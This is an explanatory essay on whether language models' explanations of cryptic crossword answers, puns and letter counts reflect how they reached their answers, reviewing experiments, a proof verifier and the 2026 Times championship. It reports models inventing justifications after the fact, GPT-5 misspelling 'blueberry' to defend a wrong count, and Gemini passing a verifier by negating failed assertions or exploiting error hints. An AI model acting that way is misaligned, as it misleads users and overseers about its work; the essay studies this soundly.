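The models in that study are now old. Current models usually reason at length in text the user may not see, then write a visible explanation. Chatterjee tested whether this explanation affects the answer, using 463 clues from *The Times* with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. In the standard prompt, Chatterjee asked for the definition, the type of wordplay and an explanation before the answer, and in another version asked for the answer first. Changing the order made no detectable difference to either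 model's accuracy.

Chatterjee concludes that the model searches for wordplay mostly in its hidden reasoning. If so, an explanation printed above the answer may be just as post-hoc as one printed below it, because the model had reached the answer before it wrote any explanation.

Dropping the explanation altogether did make Gemini less accurate. When the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence level, 90.1 percent of its answers were right, down from 98.5 percent. It also timed out less often, on 15.3 percent of clues instead of 25.1 percent, so some of the extra errors may have come from hard clues it would otherwise have left unanswered. But among the 315 clues it finished under both prompts, it lost nine correct answers that met the solver's confidence threshold and gained none. Claude's accuracy fell by only 2 points, which could be chance.

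Chatterjee thinks that having to give the wordplay reduces guessing. On this account, a model that has found a word to fit the definition but no wordplay to support it keeps looking until time runs out. The wordplay would then affect whether Gemini answers at all, even if the definition suggested the word. "The definition suggested it and the anagram confirmed it" would be a faithful explanation, and many human solvers would describe their own solving the same way.

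### Announced changes of approach

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an apparent change of mind, such as "wait" followed by a different kind of wordplay. This is also a claim about how the model reached its answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how often these changes occur and whether they help in cryptic clues, mathematics problems and sliding-block puzzles.

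They counted a change of approach only if the reasoning contained an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", followed by a material revision, such as dropping a candidate answer or switching method. They used GPT-4o as the judge, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human judges on 18 of 20 mathematics transcripts. In one example, the clue is "Shoe liner at home on fish (6)". The solver looks for a hidden word, finds that nothing in the clue indicates one, and switches to joining IN ("at home") and SOLE ("fish") to make INSOLE.

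Such changes occurred in 6.31 percent of transcripts across all the trained models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered correctly 2.57 percent of the time after a change and 16.44 percent of the time without one. This gap mostly reflects the mix of tasks, since about 83 percent of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved whatever it wrote.

The crossword results are less clear. The model attempted 130 artificial clues many times, at different stages of training and different *temperatures* (a setting that controls how random its output is). It changed approach in 1.22 percent of attempts, and was right in 20.1 percent of those and 9.6 percent of the rest. After adjusting for the clue and the temperature, the advantage shrank to about 3 points and could be chance. At the highest temperature, attempts with a change of approach were less accurate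 than the rest. The paper's separate analysis of uncertainty gives a disadvantage of 6.2 points for what seems to be the same set of attempts, so I would not put much weight on either figure.

GPT-4o changed approach on 3 to 7 percent of its attempts at these clues, and at every temperature it was less accurate when it did. With the temperature at zero, it was right 37.7 percent of the time after a change and 73.3 percent otherwise. This doesn't show that changing approach lowered its accuracy, because a solver usually gives up on a first idea when the clue is hard, and hard clues produce more wrong answers anyway.

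d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "Aha!" moment for something stricter. The model must have failed on a problem at all earlier stages of training, rarely changed approach on it before, and now do better when it changes approach than it does on average. Only 1.79 percent of samples met this standard.

They also made Qwen2.5-1.5B try again after a sentence telling it to reconsider. On mathematics, this raised accuracy from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. On crosswords, it corrected 5,380 answers but turned 5,004 correct answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

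For crosswords, then, "wait, it isn't an anagram" is weak evidence that the model has found something better. The evidence is even weaker in this study because the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so the phrase may show only that the model was following instructions. The study also did not test whether an announced change produced the final answer. A test could stop the model just before the "wait", make it answer immediately, and check whether it already gives the same word.

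### Adding explanations to the name swap

The name-swapping experiment also tests faithfulness if the model has to explain each answer. Suppose a model answers BERT to the original clue and says that it rearranged "Bret". The tester then gives it "Confused, John makes a language model (4)". If it again answers BERT and says that this is an anagram of "John", comparing the letters is enough to show that the new explanation is false. This also casts doubt on the original explanation, even though "Bret" is an anagram of BERT, because the model gave the same answer and the same kind of reason when the letters supported neither.

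That doubt doesn't prove the explanation unfaithful, because the model may have used the letters of "Bret" when they worked and fallen back on the definition when they didn't. The tester should therefore also try the definition alone, "A language model (4)". If the model answers BERT nine times out of ten from that, the anagram could add little, and comparing answers will reveal little about whether the model used it. If it answers BERT one time in twenty from the definition, but four times in five with either "Bret" or "Treb", the letters made a difference.

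T5's results give a rough idea of what such a test could catch. T5 solved 33.3 percent of the clues with the original name and 7.0 percent with a wrong one. If it had cited the anagram for every clue it solved with the original name, and those clues included all the ones it solved with a wrong name, about a fifth of the citations would have been for answers it could reach without the letters. The true share could be higher, since a wrong name may have led T5 away from answers it could otherwise have found from the definition.

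Clues with a vague definition work better. Take these three, invented for the purpose:

- "Confused, Liam finds a country (4)" gives MALI.
- "Confused, Mona finds a country (4)" gives OMAN.
- "Confused, Rina finds a country (4)" gives IRAN.

The definition and length are the same in each version and also fit Peru, Cuba and Chad, so only the letters can identify the right country. Every version is a proper clue, whereas a capable model may notice that the "John" clue is broken and behave differently. The letters also determine exactly how the answer should change. If a model answers MALI to all three and cites an anagram each time, its explanation is sound only for "Liam", and the other two answers are reason not to believe that one either. The tester can also scramble the names to check that the model isn't just associating "Mona" with Oman.

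Passing this test would show that the letters affected the answer, but not that the model rearranged them. A model could give the same answers by recognising a familiar word from its letters, as T5 seems to have done. A pass would therefore support the bare explanation "it's an anagram of Mona", but an explanation that describes trying out different orders would need further evidence.

The tester should ask for an explanation with every version of the clue, including the definition alone. Gemini guessed more freely when it didn't have to give the wordplay, so a tester who collected answers first and explanations later could be comparing two ways of solving.

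## Checking wordplay explanations against the letters

Swapping the name in a clue requires asking the model again, but a reader often has only one clue, one answer and one explanation. If the explanation cites an anagram, the reader can still check whether the letters match.

### Comparing letter counts

Two strings are anagrams of each other when every letter of the alphabet occurs equally often in both. Ignoring spaces and capitals, the condition is

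#ℓ(answer) = #ℓ(source) for every letter ℓ from a to z,

where the source is whatever text the explanation claims to rearrange. It isn't enough for the same letters to appear in both. "Allot" and "total" each have five letters and use only a, l, o and t, but "allot" has two l's and "total" has two t's.

Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar, who tested language models on cryptic clues in 2024, reported an explanation from ChatGPT in which "pan" and "to cook cheese" give "parmesan". Removing p, a and n from "parmesan" leaves r, m, e, s and a. "To cook cheese" has twelve letters, but not the right ones:

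| Letter still needed | r | m | e | s | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in "to cook cheese" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The anagram claim is therefore false. Another kind of wordplay, in which "pan" is wrapped around other letters, doesn't work either. It would split "parmesan" into PA, RMESA and N, so "to cook cheese" would have to mean "rmesa", which isn't a word. A setter could use "smear", which has the same five letters. Pans, cooking and cheese all have something to do with parmesan, which may be why ChatGPT came up with this explanation.

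The reader must first decide which words are supposed to supply the letters. In "Offer of support also broadcast (8)", the answer, PROPOSAL, is PROP ("support") plus an anagram of "also". The explanation "PROP plus an anagram of 'also'" passes the check. "An anagram of 'support also'" fails because that phrase has eleven letters and the answer has eight, although a lenient reader might accept it as shorthand.

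An explanation may also state that the letters match when the model has not compared them. The crossword prompt that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used includes the instruction that "letter accounting must be exact", and one of its worked examples contains the phrase "Accounting exact", which a model could easily copy whatever the letters are. The clue in that example is "Mix TEA for a hot drink (3)", and the answer is TEA. The answer passes the letter count because it is the same word, but its letters are in the same order, so it isn't an anagram. A check should also require the order to change.

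### One hundred new clues

Counting letters can't verify explanations that rely on synonyms or on words that sound alike, so Saha and colleagues used human judges in the audit that found the faulty AREA explanation. The audit covered GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning on 100 clues from Lovatts, a puzzle publisher. All the clues appeared after 20 May 2024, too late to be in the model's training data. The three judges disagreed about only four responses and settled those by discussion.

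| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong answer | 13 | 22 |

Of the 65 correct answers, 17 (26 percent) had unsound reasoning. With so few answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17 to 38 percent. The results come from a 2024 model on clues it found fairly easy. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 62 percent of the full set of new Lovatts clues but only 18.5 percent of a set of new clues from *The Guardian*, so the rate of unsound reasoning might be quite different on harder puzzles.

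Checking the reasoning helped identify wrong answers. When the reasoning was sound, 79 percent of the answers were correct (48 of 61), compared with 44 percent (17 of 39) when it was unsound.

The judges called the reasoning sound for 13 wrong answers. In one published example, the clue is "Be earlier because of self-esteem" and the answer is FOREGO, from FOR ("because of") and EGO ("self-esteem"). GPT-4 Turbo generated EGO, tried PREGO and PRECEDE, and finally answered BEFORE, with the explanation that a person's ego can drive them to be first. This explanation may contain no false statement, but it doesn't build BEFORE from the clue, so it would fail a stricter definition of soundness that also requires the steps to lead to the answer. If the judges were equally lenient with correct answers, the true share of those answers with unsound reasoning is above 26 percent.

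Letter counts could check only some of these explanations. Twenty-seven of the clues mainly required solving an anagram, and another 18 mainly required finding the answer hidden in the clue. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74 percent of the anagrams and 56 percent of the hidden words, but Saha and colleagues don't report soundness by type of clue.

### From unsound to unfaithful

The 17 correct answers with unsound reasoning suggest that the model sometimes reached its answer in a different way from the one it described. For example, the answer to "Fur stayed in audition for medical help" is FIRST AID, because "fur stayed" sounds like it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that "stayed" sounds like "aid" and that the parts didn't form a clear word, then proposed "first aid" anyway, noting that it fits "medical help". The wordplay it described hadn't produced the answer, so the definition probably did, although the sound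 of "fur stayed" may have helped.

But an unsound explanation can still be largely faithful. The judges' instructions gave "BULKY has 4 characters" as an example of an error to look for. A model might find BULKY through the wordplay it describes and then miscount the letters. The whole response would count as unsound, even though the miscount played no part in finding the answer.

A model can also act on a false belief. Chatterjee describes a clue with the definition "Make poor" and the answer PAUPERIZE, in which PRIZE, meaning "value", goes around four other letters. Claude Fable 5 treated PRISE as a variant of PRIZE and answered PAUPERISE. The explanation is unsound because "prise" means "lever" in British English. It would still be faithful if the model took "prise" to mean "value" and that mistake produced the answer. But the model may instead have chosen the spelling PAUPERISE first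 and then invented a meaning for PRISE to justify it.

The 48 correct answers with sound reasoning are just as hard to interpret, because the model may have got some of them from the definition and found the wordplay afterwards.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share d of the correct answers came from the definition alone, and that the model managed to write sound wordplay for a fraction f of those. Suppose also that it made some error in a fraction e of its explanations when it really had used the wordplay. Then

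share of unsound explanations = d(1 − f) + (1 − d)e.

In the audit, this share was 0.26. If the model never made errors when it had used the wordplay (e = 0) and could never write sound wordplay afterwards (f = 0), then d is 26 percent. With e still at 0, d rises to 52 percent if f = 0.5, and to 100 percent if f = 0.74, which would mean that every correct answer came from the definition. But d could also be zero, if the model always used the wordplay and made an error 26 percent of the time. We can therefore learn almost nothing about d from the audit alone.

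A tester could estimate f by giving the model the correct answers to clues it had failed to solve and asking it for the wordplay. Those clues would probably be harder than average, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

### Turning wordplay into code

Human judges are slow, so Andrews and Witteveen (2025), in *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving*, had a program do the checking. Their system builds on a verifier that they first described in 2024, and works as follows:

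1. A language model with 9 billion parameters, trained on about 470,000 clues, proposes 20 answers. The system replaces any that have the wrong length and drops any that are missing from a crossword dictionary.
2. Another model of the same size, trained on about 16,800 explanations by human solvers, receives each distinct answer and writes ten versions of the definition and wordplay that might justify it.
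3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites each version as a short Python program consisting of *assertions*, statements that must be true for the program to pass.
4. The verifier checks every assertion. If any fail, it sends back error messages with hints, and Gemini can rewrite the program up to twice.
5. If a program passes, the system treats its answer as proved. If none passes for any answer, the system falls back on the answer that came up most often in the first step.

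For example, the answer to "Research done, primarily on most of magical beings (5)" is DELVE. The main assertions in the program for it are:

| Assertion | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|
| "Primarily" can tell the solver to take first letters | Looks for the closest match in a list of indicators |
| The first letter of DONE is D | Compares the letters |
| "Magical beings" can mean ELVES | Tries a thesaurus, then old answers from ordinary crosswords, then asks a language model |
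| ELVES without its last letter is ELVE | Compares the letters |
| D and ELVE make DELVE | Compares the letters |
| "Research" can mean DELVE | Same method as for "magical beings" |

The verifier checks letters exactly. It has a separate function for testing anagrams because Andrews and Witteveen found that language models had trouble recognising them. It is much less reliable at checking meanings, since setters choose definitions that are only loosely related to the answer. In one clue, "damaged" defines UNDERMINED, which the verifier may reject as too distant even though the wordplay makes the answer certain.

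A program can also pass without proving anything, and Andrews and Witteveen list several ways this could happen. The program could consist entirely of comments, or contain a condition that skips the assertions. When an assertion fails, Gemini sometimes replaces it with its negation, which then passes. The assertions might all be true but unconnected, so that the pieces of wordplay never combine to form the answer. The verifier requires at least two assertions, which only partly solves the first of these problems.

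Even a flawless proof doesn't explain how the system thought of DELVE, because the first model proposed it before any wordplay explanation existed. As an account of that step, the proof would be sound but unfaithful. It could still be a faithful account of why the system chose DELVE over its other candidates, since the system made that choice because DELVE's program passed. Andrews and Witteveen put the answer first because they had noticed that GPT-4 tended to settle on an idea early in its reasoning and rarely started afresh.

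### Near misses

A useful verifier has to reject wrong answers that nearly fit. The answer to "Wader woman has on (5)" is HERON, from HER and ON, but the first model proposed EGRET more often than anything else. When the second model had to justify EGRET, it produced these attempts:

| Wordplay offered for EGRET | Do the letters match? |
|---|---|
| HER ("woman") and REG ("on") | No, there is no t, and the h and one r are left over |
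| EG ("woman has") and RET ("on") | Yes |
| HER ("woman") around EG ("on") | No, there is an h where EGRET needs a t |

Comparing letters rules out two of these. The remaining one spells EGRET correctly but is still nonsense, because "woman has" doesn't mean EG. Any word can be cut into pieces that spell it, so a verifier that checked only the letters would accept almost any answer.

The hints can undermine the checks on meaning. Chatterjee tried the verifier with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five pairs of clues and answers. One clue was "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)", whose answer is EBRO. To justify the wrong answer ERNE, also a river, the model reversed RE (Royal Engineers, "soldiers") to get ER, then added NE as an abbreviation for "position". The verifier rejected that abbreviation, but its error message listed the meanings it would accept for NE, including north-east.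 The model then rewrote the assertion to say that NE is short for "North-East", and the assertion passed even though "North-East" isn't in the clue.

The program for ERNE failed in the end, but only on a formatting requirement. The program for EBRO also failed, after the model treated E, B, R and O as four separate abbreviations. The intended wordplay seems to be OR ("other ranks") followed by BE ("occupy a position"), all reversed. The verifier rejected all five pairs, including the two with correct answers. Five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the ERNE case shows that a model can use feedback to make a bad explanation look better without finding new support in the clue.

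A near miss can also differ from the correct answer by a single letter. In one of Chatterjee's harder puzzles, HALL, O and A make HALLOA, but the models gave the more familiar spelling HOLLOA. A letter count would catch this, since HOLLOA needs two o's and the wordplay supplies only one. A letter count wouldn't catch PAUPERISE, because the letters fit once you accept PRISE, and only a dictionary shows that PRISE has the wrong meaning.

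### Does verification improve the answers?

Andrews and Witteveen tested their system on clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*, with no crossing letters to help. The percentages of clues solved were:

| Method | Clues in each set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with five examples | 1,000 | 29.8 | 27.6 |
| Most frequent of 20 proposed answers | 1,000 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| Full system, with Gemini writing the programs | 200 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
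| Full system, using only 9-billion-parameter models | 200 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Answer whose wordplay the model finds most probable | 200 | 21.0 | 20.5 |

They estimate a 92 percent probability that the full system with Gemini is really better than GPT-4o on the test clues. Its advantage over taking the most frequent answer is less clear, at 7 points on the test set and 1.4 on the validation set. With 200 clues, a result has a standard error of about 3.3 points.

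Chatterjee judges the verifier more harshly. According to comments in the system's published code, choosing the answer with the most accepted proofs solved only 14 percent of the 200 validation clues, while choosing the most frequent answer solved 28 percent. But this version had no fallback, so every clue without an accepted proof counted as a failure. A verifier that rarely accepted proofs would score badly even if every proof it accepted were right. To judge how far to trust an accepted proof, we would need to know how often answers with accepted proofs were correct.

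Andrews and Witteveen think that some invalid proofs passed the check. On the easiest clues in the test set, the full system with Gemini solved 46.7 percent, while choosing the most frequent answer solved 55.3 percent. They attribute the gap to bad proofs overruling good guesses. Judging from the scores, only about 15 of the 200 clues were in this category, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

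The last row of the table shows the result of skipping the verifier and choosing the answer whose wordplay the model gave the highest probability. This worked worse than ignoring the wordplay and taking the most frequent answer. Andrews and Witteveen noticed that the model gave high probability to simply worded but "completely fictitious" wordplay. The probability a model assigns to wordplay is therefore a poor test of whether the wordplay works.

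### Puns that no longer work

The attempts to justify EGRET show what a model may write when no good explanation exists. Researchers have created the same situation on a larger scale by damaging puns. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, took 200 puns and replaced the key word of each in four ways:

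- with a word of similar meaning ("wyvern");
- with a word that has the other meaning ("prolong");
- with nonsense that sounds similar ("brag gone");
- with a random word ("tick").

They then asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33 percent of the sentences with similar-sounding nonsense and 59 percent of those with a word for the other meaning. Its results for the remaining two kinds were between these figures. All seven models correctly rejected at least about 80 percent of a separate set of random sentences, so they weren't just calling everything a pun.

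GPT-4o's prompt also told it to name the two words behind any pun it found, so when it wrongly said yes, it had to explain a pun that wasn't there. Five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models, which had named both the words and their meanings. They found these faults, with some answers having more than one:

| Fault in the explanation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
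|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence doesn't support a claimed meaning | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words don't look or sound enough alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word doesn't have the claimed meaning | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The models usually knew what the words meant. More often, they wrongly claimed that two words sounded alike or that the sentence brought both meanings to mind. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that tokenization contributes to the mistakes about sound and spelling, but didn't test this. The judges examined only wrong answers, so the table doesn't show how often the models' explanations are faulty overall.

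Familiar phrasing seems to be part of the problem. In an existing collection of test sentences, 171 of the 173 that used one of six stock patterns, such as "Old ... never die, they just ...", were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo built a new set with 600 puns and 600 ordinary sentences in these patterns. When GPT-4o called a sentence a pun, it was right 97.9 percent of the time on the existing collection but only 79.7 percent on the new one. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) had earlier found that ChatGPT could explain puns that fit a pattern it had learned but failed on other kinds.

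Still, asking for the two words as an explanation generally made every model except Mistral's more accurate than giving it only a definition and examples. The models had to write "yes" or "no" before the words, so for a model that doesn't reason first, the written explanation can't have improved the answer. Being asked for an explanation may have made the model stricter about saying yes, much as Gemini guessed less when it had to supply the wordplay for a crossword clue.

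Some wrong "yes" answers are understandable. "Brag gone" still brings "drag on" to mind, and Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may be reconstructing the original puns. They also acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a pun and that some replacements may have created new ones by accident. Reconstruction is less likely to explain wrong answers on the random replacements, since "tick" sounds nothing like "drag on".

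Damaged puns could also test faithfulness, like swapped names in crossword clues. If a model explains the original sentence as a play on "dragon" and "drag on", and gives the same explanation when the sentence ends in "tick", its first explanation becomes doubtful too. Zangari and Marcuzzo's results show that models will explain puns that don't exist. The results don't pair explanations of the original and damaged sentences, so they don't show how often explanations of real puns depend on the words they cite.

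## How current reasoning models handle letters and crosswords

Most of the faulty explanations of crosswords and puns came from models from 2024 and early 2025. *Reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, make far fewer such mistakes. But people still post examples of new products miscounting letters, and some of these include explanations that anyone can check.

### Miscounts in public

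*AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (August 2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduced arguments between users and chatbots. One user spelled "strawberry" out, counting one r in S-T-R and two more in A-W-B-E-R-R. The chatbot replied that splitting up the word only made it seem to have three r's. In another argument, the chatbot wrote that the r in "straw" is part of the word but "doesn't change the overall count". It was already defending a count of two, and any reason for leaving out one r would have fitted, so this reply may not be a report of having counted only the r's in "berry", though it sounds like one.

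Early reasoning models made similar mistakes. Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (January 2025) discusses a request for a paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell CODE. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used the first letters but said they were the second. OpenAI's o1 also used the first letters, although it came close to getting it right when the blogger retried it. The more expensive o1 pro succeeded after thinking for four minutes and ten seconds. First-letter acrostics are common, so R1 may well have written one and then described it in the words of the request.

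The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and promoted as having PhD-level expertise. That day the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) asked it how many b's there are in "blueberry". It answered three and repeated that answer through several rounds of objections. A forum post by speak easy (2025), *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT-5 and its hyped 'PhD level' intelligence struggled*, copies a news report that quotes one of its defences: "blueberry is one of those words where the middle almost trips you up". This suggests that the middle of the word has a double b, but it has a single b between two e's. Sherwood News reported that GPT-5 also listed Indiana and Illinois among the states with an r in their names.

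One of Healy's students also asked the blueberry question and got the right answer. At the time, ChatGPT sent some questions to a reasoning model and others to a faster one, so Healy and the student may have used different models. Asking ChatGPT which model it was didn't help, since it identified itself to the Irish news site The Journal as GPT-4o.

In repeated trials that month, GPT-5's chat version, which doesn't reason before answering, was often wrong about "blueberry" but always right about "strawberry". Most other leading models were always right about both. In one wrong answer, the GPT-5 chat version said there were three b's and then supported this by spelling the word "blueberrby". Because the count came first, the model probably misspelled the word to fit it.

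Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT still counted two r's in "strawberry" after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In September 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the e's in "seventeen".

A transcript shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. If a model gets a question right 99 percent of the time and a million people ask it, ten thousand of them will see a wrong answer and some will post it. The same model would have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of answering a hundred times without a mistake. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). That score covers easy questions in general,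 so it doesn't give an error rate for counting letters.

### Counting in writing

A reader of Language Log asked DeepSeek how many r's are in "strawberry" and posted the reply. DeepSeek wrote the ten letters on separate lines, then went through them again, marking each as an r or not and keeping a running count. It listed the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, recounted them, and answered three.

Each of these steps needs very little computation. To write "Count: 2" beside the second r, the model has to recognise the letter and add one to the last number it wrote. The letter and the number are both tokens in its input by then, so the limits of a single forward pass hardly matter. At the end, it can copy the last number as its answer. If DeepSeek worked this way, it did the counting in the text it wrote, and "I checked each letter in turn" would be a faithful explanation.

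The transcript alone isn't enough to confirm this, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo's running tally. DeepSeek may have already known the answer to such a famous question, or the list may be a cleaned-up copy of earlier hidden reasoning.

The "seventeen" video shows that a model can spell a word out without using the letters. As Landymore tells it, ChatGPT's voice mode answered three, spelled S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n correctly, and said that those were three e's. The spelling came after the answer and didn't change it, even when the user objected. ChatGPT had suggested that it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee said that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question on to a stronger one but didn't do so here. (If it works directly on sound, the letters it spoke may not have been separate text tokens either.)

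*SubTokenTest* measures how often models succeed at practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as reading a text map or hiding part of a phone number. It has 1,700 test items in ten groups of tasks, which don't include counting the letters in a word. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers on most of the tasks, but the alignment rate for aligned tables. "Low" and "high" are settings for how much o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, may reason.

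| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the keystrokes for a text | 86 | 95 | 90 | 99 | 95 | 96 | 13 | 42 |
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 14 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 | 86 | 98 | 0 | 2 |
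| Restore text with altered characters | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 | 20 | 47 | 12 | 1 |
| Mask digits in private numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 | 86 | 88 | 8 | 2 |
| Draw an aligned table | 41 | 24 | 21 | 36 | 34 | 59 | 6 | 1 |
| Read the structure of a tree diagram | 78 | 95 | 43 | 96 | 83 | 95 | 25 | 32 |
| Read a Sokoban map | 79 | 99 | 48 | 98 | 74 | 89 | 37 | 69 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 | 42 | 97 | 35 | 27 |

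The large reasoning models (R1, GPT-5 and o4-mini) usually did much better than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, which don't reason before answering. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 reveals little about the effect of reasoning alone, because the models differ in many other ways. V3 and R1 are a fairer comparison, since DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. The best comparison is between o4-mini's two settings, which differ only in the amount of reasoning. On the Gomoku diagonals, increasing the reasoning from about 2,100 to 13,000 tokens raised the score from 42 to 97 percent.

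The reasoning often consists of spelling things out. For example, R1 split the Gomoku boards into single characters in its chain of thought. Together with o4-mini's results, this is good evidence that writing out the characters helps produce the answers, although nobody edited the characters to see whether the answers would change.

The method uses many tokens. On the two keystroke tasks, V3 used 21 tokens on average and R1 used 2,102. R1 once used more than 12,000 tokens going over a single row of a board. More reasoning can also make results worse. When the researchers forced a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output to reason for longer on the biological sequences, its score peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then fell.

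Writing helps only if the model can write the right characters. That 7-billion-parameter model did worse on most tasks than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. It got 11 percent of the Sokoban items right, while the ordinary model got 29 percent. Probes on the ordinary model recovered letter counts best from normal words, less well from misspelled words, and worst from random letters. This may partly explain why small models fail to rebuild texts from keystrokes.

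Even GPT-5 encoded or decoded only 40 percent of the cipher texts perfectly. But its answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct ones, so it mostly made small mistakes in long texts. *SubTokenTest* appeared at a conference in July 2026, but the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and crosswords provide newer evidence.

### The 2026 Times Championship

On 10 October 2026, Darmok, the crossword solver that Chatterjee built, took part in the *Times* Crossword Championship in London alongside the human contestants. It solved all 210 clues in the seven puzzles. It finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while Liam Hughes, the human champion, took 10 minutes 5 seconds.

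Darmok sends each clue separately to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. It fills in an answer if Gemini or any two models give it, unless that answer clashes with a better-supported crossing answer. For the clues still open, it asks again and includes the known letters from crossing answers, as in P?U?E?I?E for PAUPERIZE. If between 1 and 100 dictionary words fit the pattern, it lists those too. Darmok also adds GPT-5.6 Sol at this stage. GPT-6 Astra works on the whole puzzle in the background.

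Crossing letters help determine the answer, but an explanation of the wordplay can easily leave them out. In a test on 463 clues, Gemini solved 97 percent of those that came with a pattern and a word list, and 64 percent of those it had to solve from the clue alone. The two groups contained different clues, so the letters may not account for the whole gap. A model that picks REDEPOSIT from a short list and then writes "anagram of ROPES TIED" has explained the wordplay correctly but omitted much of how it reached the answer. Eftekharizadeh's models similarly left out the expert's opinion that had influenced their answers. In the six weeks before the championship, Darmok solved about a quarter of its daily clues in these later rounds.

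Chatterjee also gave whole championship puzzles to single models, three times each, for 21 runs and 630 clues per model:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Perfect puzzles | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | 7 | 488 | 89 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | 19 | 570 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 16 | 509 | 1 | 120 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 11 | 471 | 12 | 147 |
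| GPT-6 Astra | September | 21 | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 15 | 450 | 0 | 180 |

GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes in three runs on each of seven puzzles, and took a median of 4 minutes 32 seconds. The three runs on each puzzle are not independent tests, and Chatterjee calculates that seven successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 35 percent per puzzle. But Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave no wrong answers either, though both left some answers blank. Claude's blanks came from a safety filter that stopped two runs, and Gemini's came from six runs that reached their token limit while repeatedly returning to one or two clues.

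Memorised answers probably do not explain this level of skill. The final version of Darmok solved 1,259 of 1,261 clues from daily puzzles that *The Times* published after all its models' training cutoffs.

### Answering before explaining

The experiment on the order of answer and explanation was part of a larger test of prompts. Chatterjee tried seven prompts on 463 clues with two models, for a total of 6,482 calls. The full prompt asked for the definition, the type of wordplay, an explanation, a draft answer, a confidence level and a final answer. Five others changed or removed parts of it, and one repeated it to measure random variation.

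In the table, a clue counts as "solved" if the answer was right and the model's stated confidence reached a set minimum. The "change" columns show the percentage-point difference from the full prompt, counting only clues that the model finished with both prompts.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved (%) | Change | Claude Fable 5, solved (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.6 | – | 79.5 | – |
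| Full, repeated | 70.2 | 0.00 | 78.0 | −0.28 |
| Answer first | 71.3 | −0.66 | 81.6 | +0.27 |
| No draft answer | 72.6 | +0.33 | 79.0 | −0.27 |
| No definition or wordplay type | 70.8 | −1.66 | 74.7 | −0.58 |
| No solving advice | 69.8 | +0.33 | 78.2 | −0.54 |
| Answer and confidence only | 73.4 | −2.86 | 81.4 | −1.04 |

(Claude's 74.7 is low because of formatting errors in its output. Allowing for those raises it to 81.0.)

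When the answer came first, Gemini lost three correct answers and gained one on the 304 clues it finished in both orders, and Claude lost five and gained six on 370. Repeating the full prompt made at least as much difference for Claude, which lost nine and gained eight. The position of the explanation clearly mattered very little, although the comparison could have missed an effect of about one percentage point, and the answer-first prompt also left out the draft answer.

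Based on the published percentages, Gemini returned 349 answers when the answer came first and got 19 wrong, compared with 332 answers and 5 wrong under the full prompt. Most of the extra mistakes were on clues it hadn't finished under the full prompt. Putting the answer first may therefore have encouraged a few guesses on hard clues, though Gemini gave 14 of the 19 wrong answers a confidence below 50.

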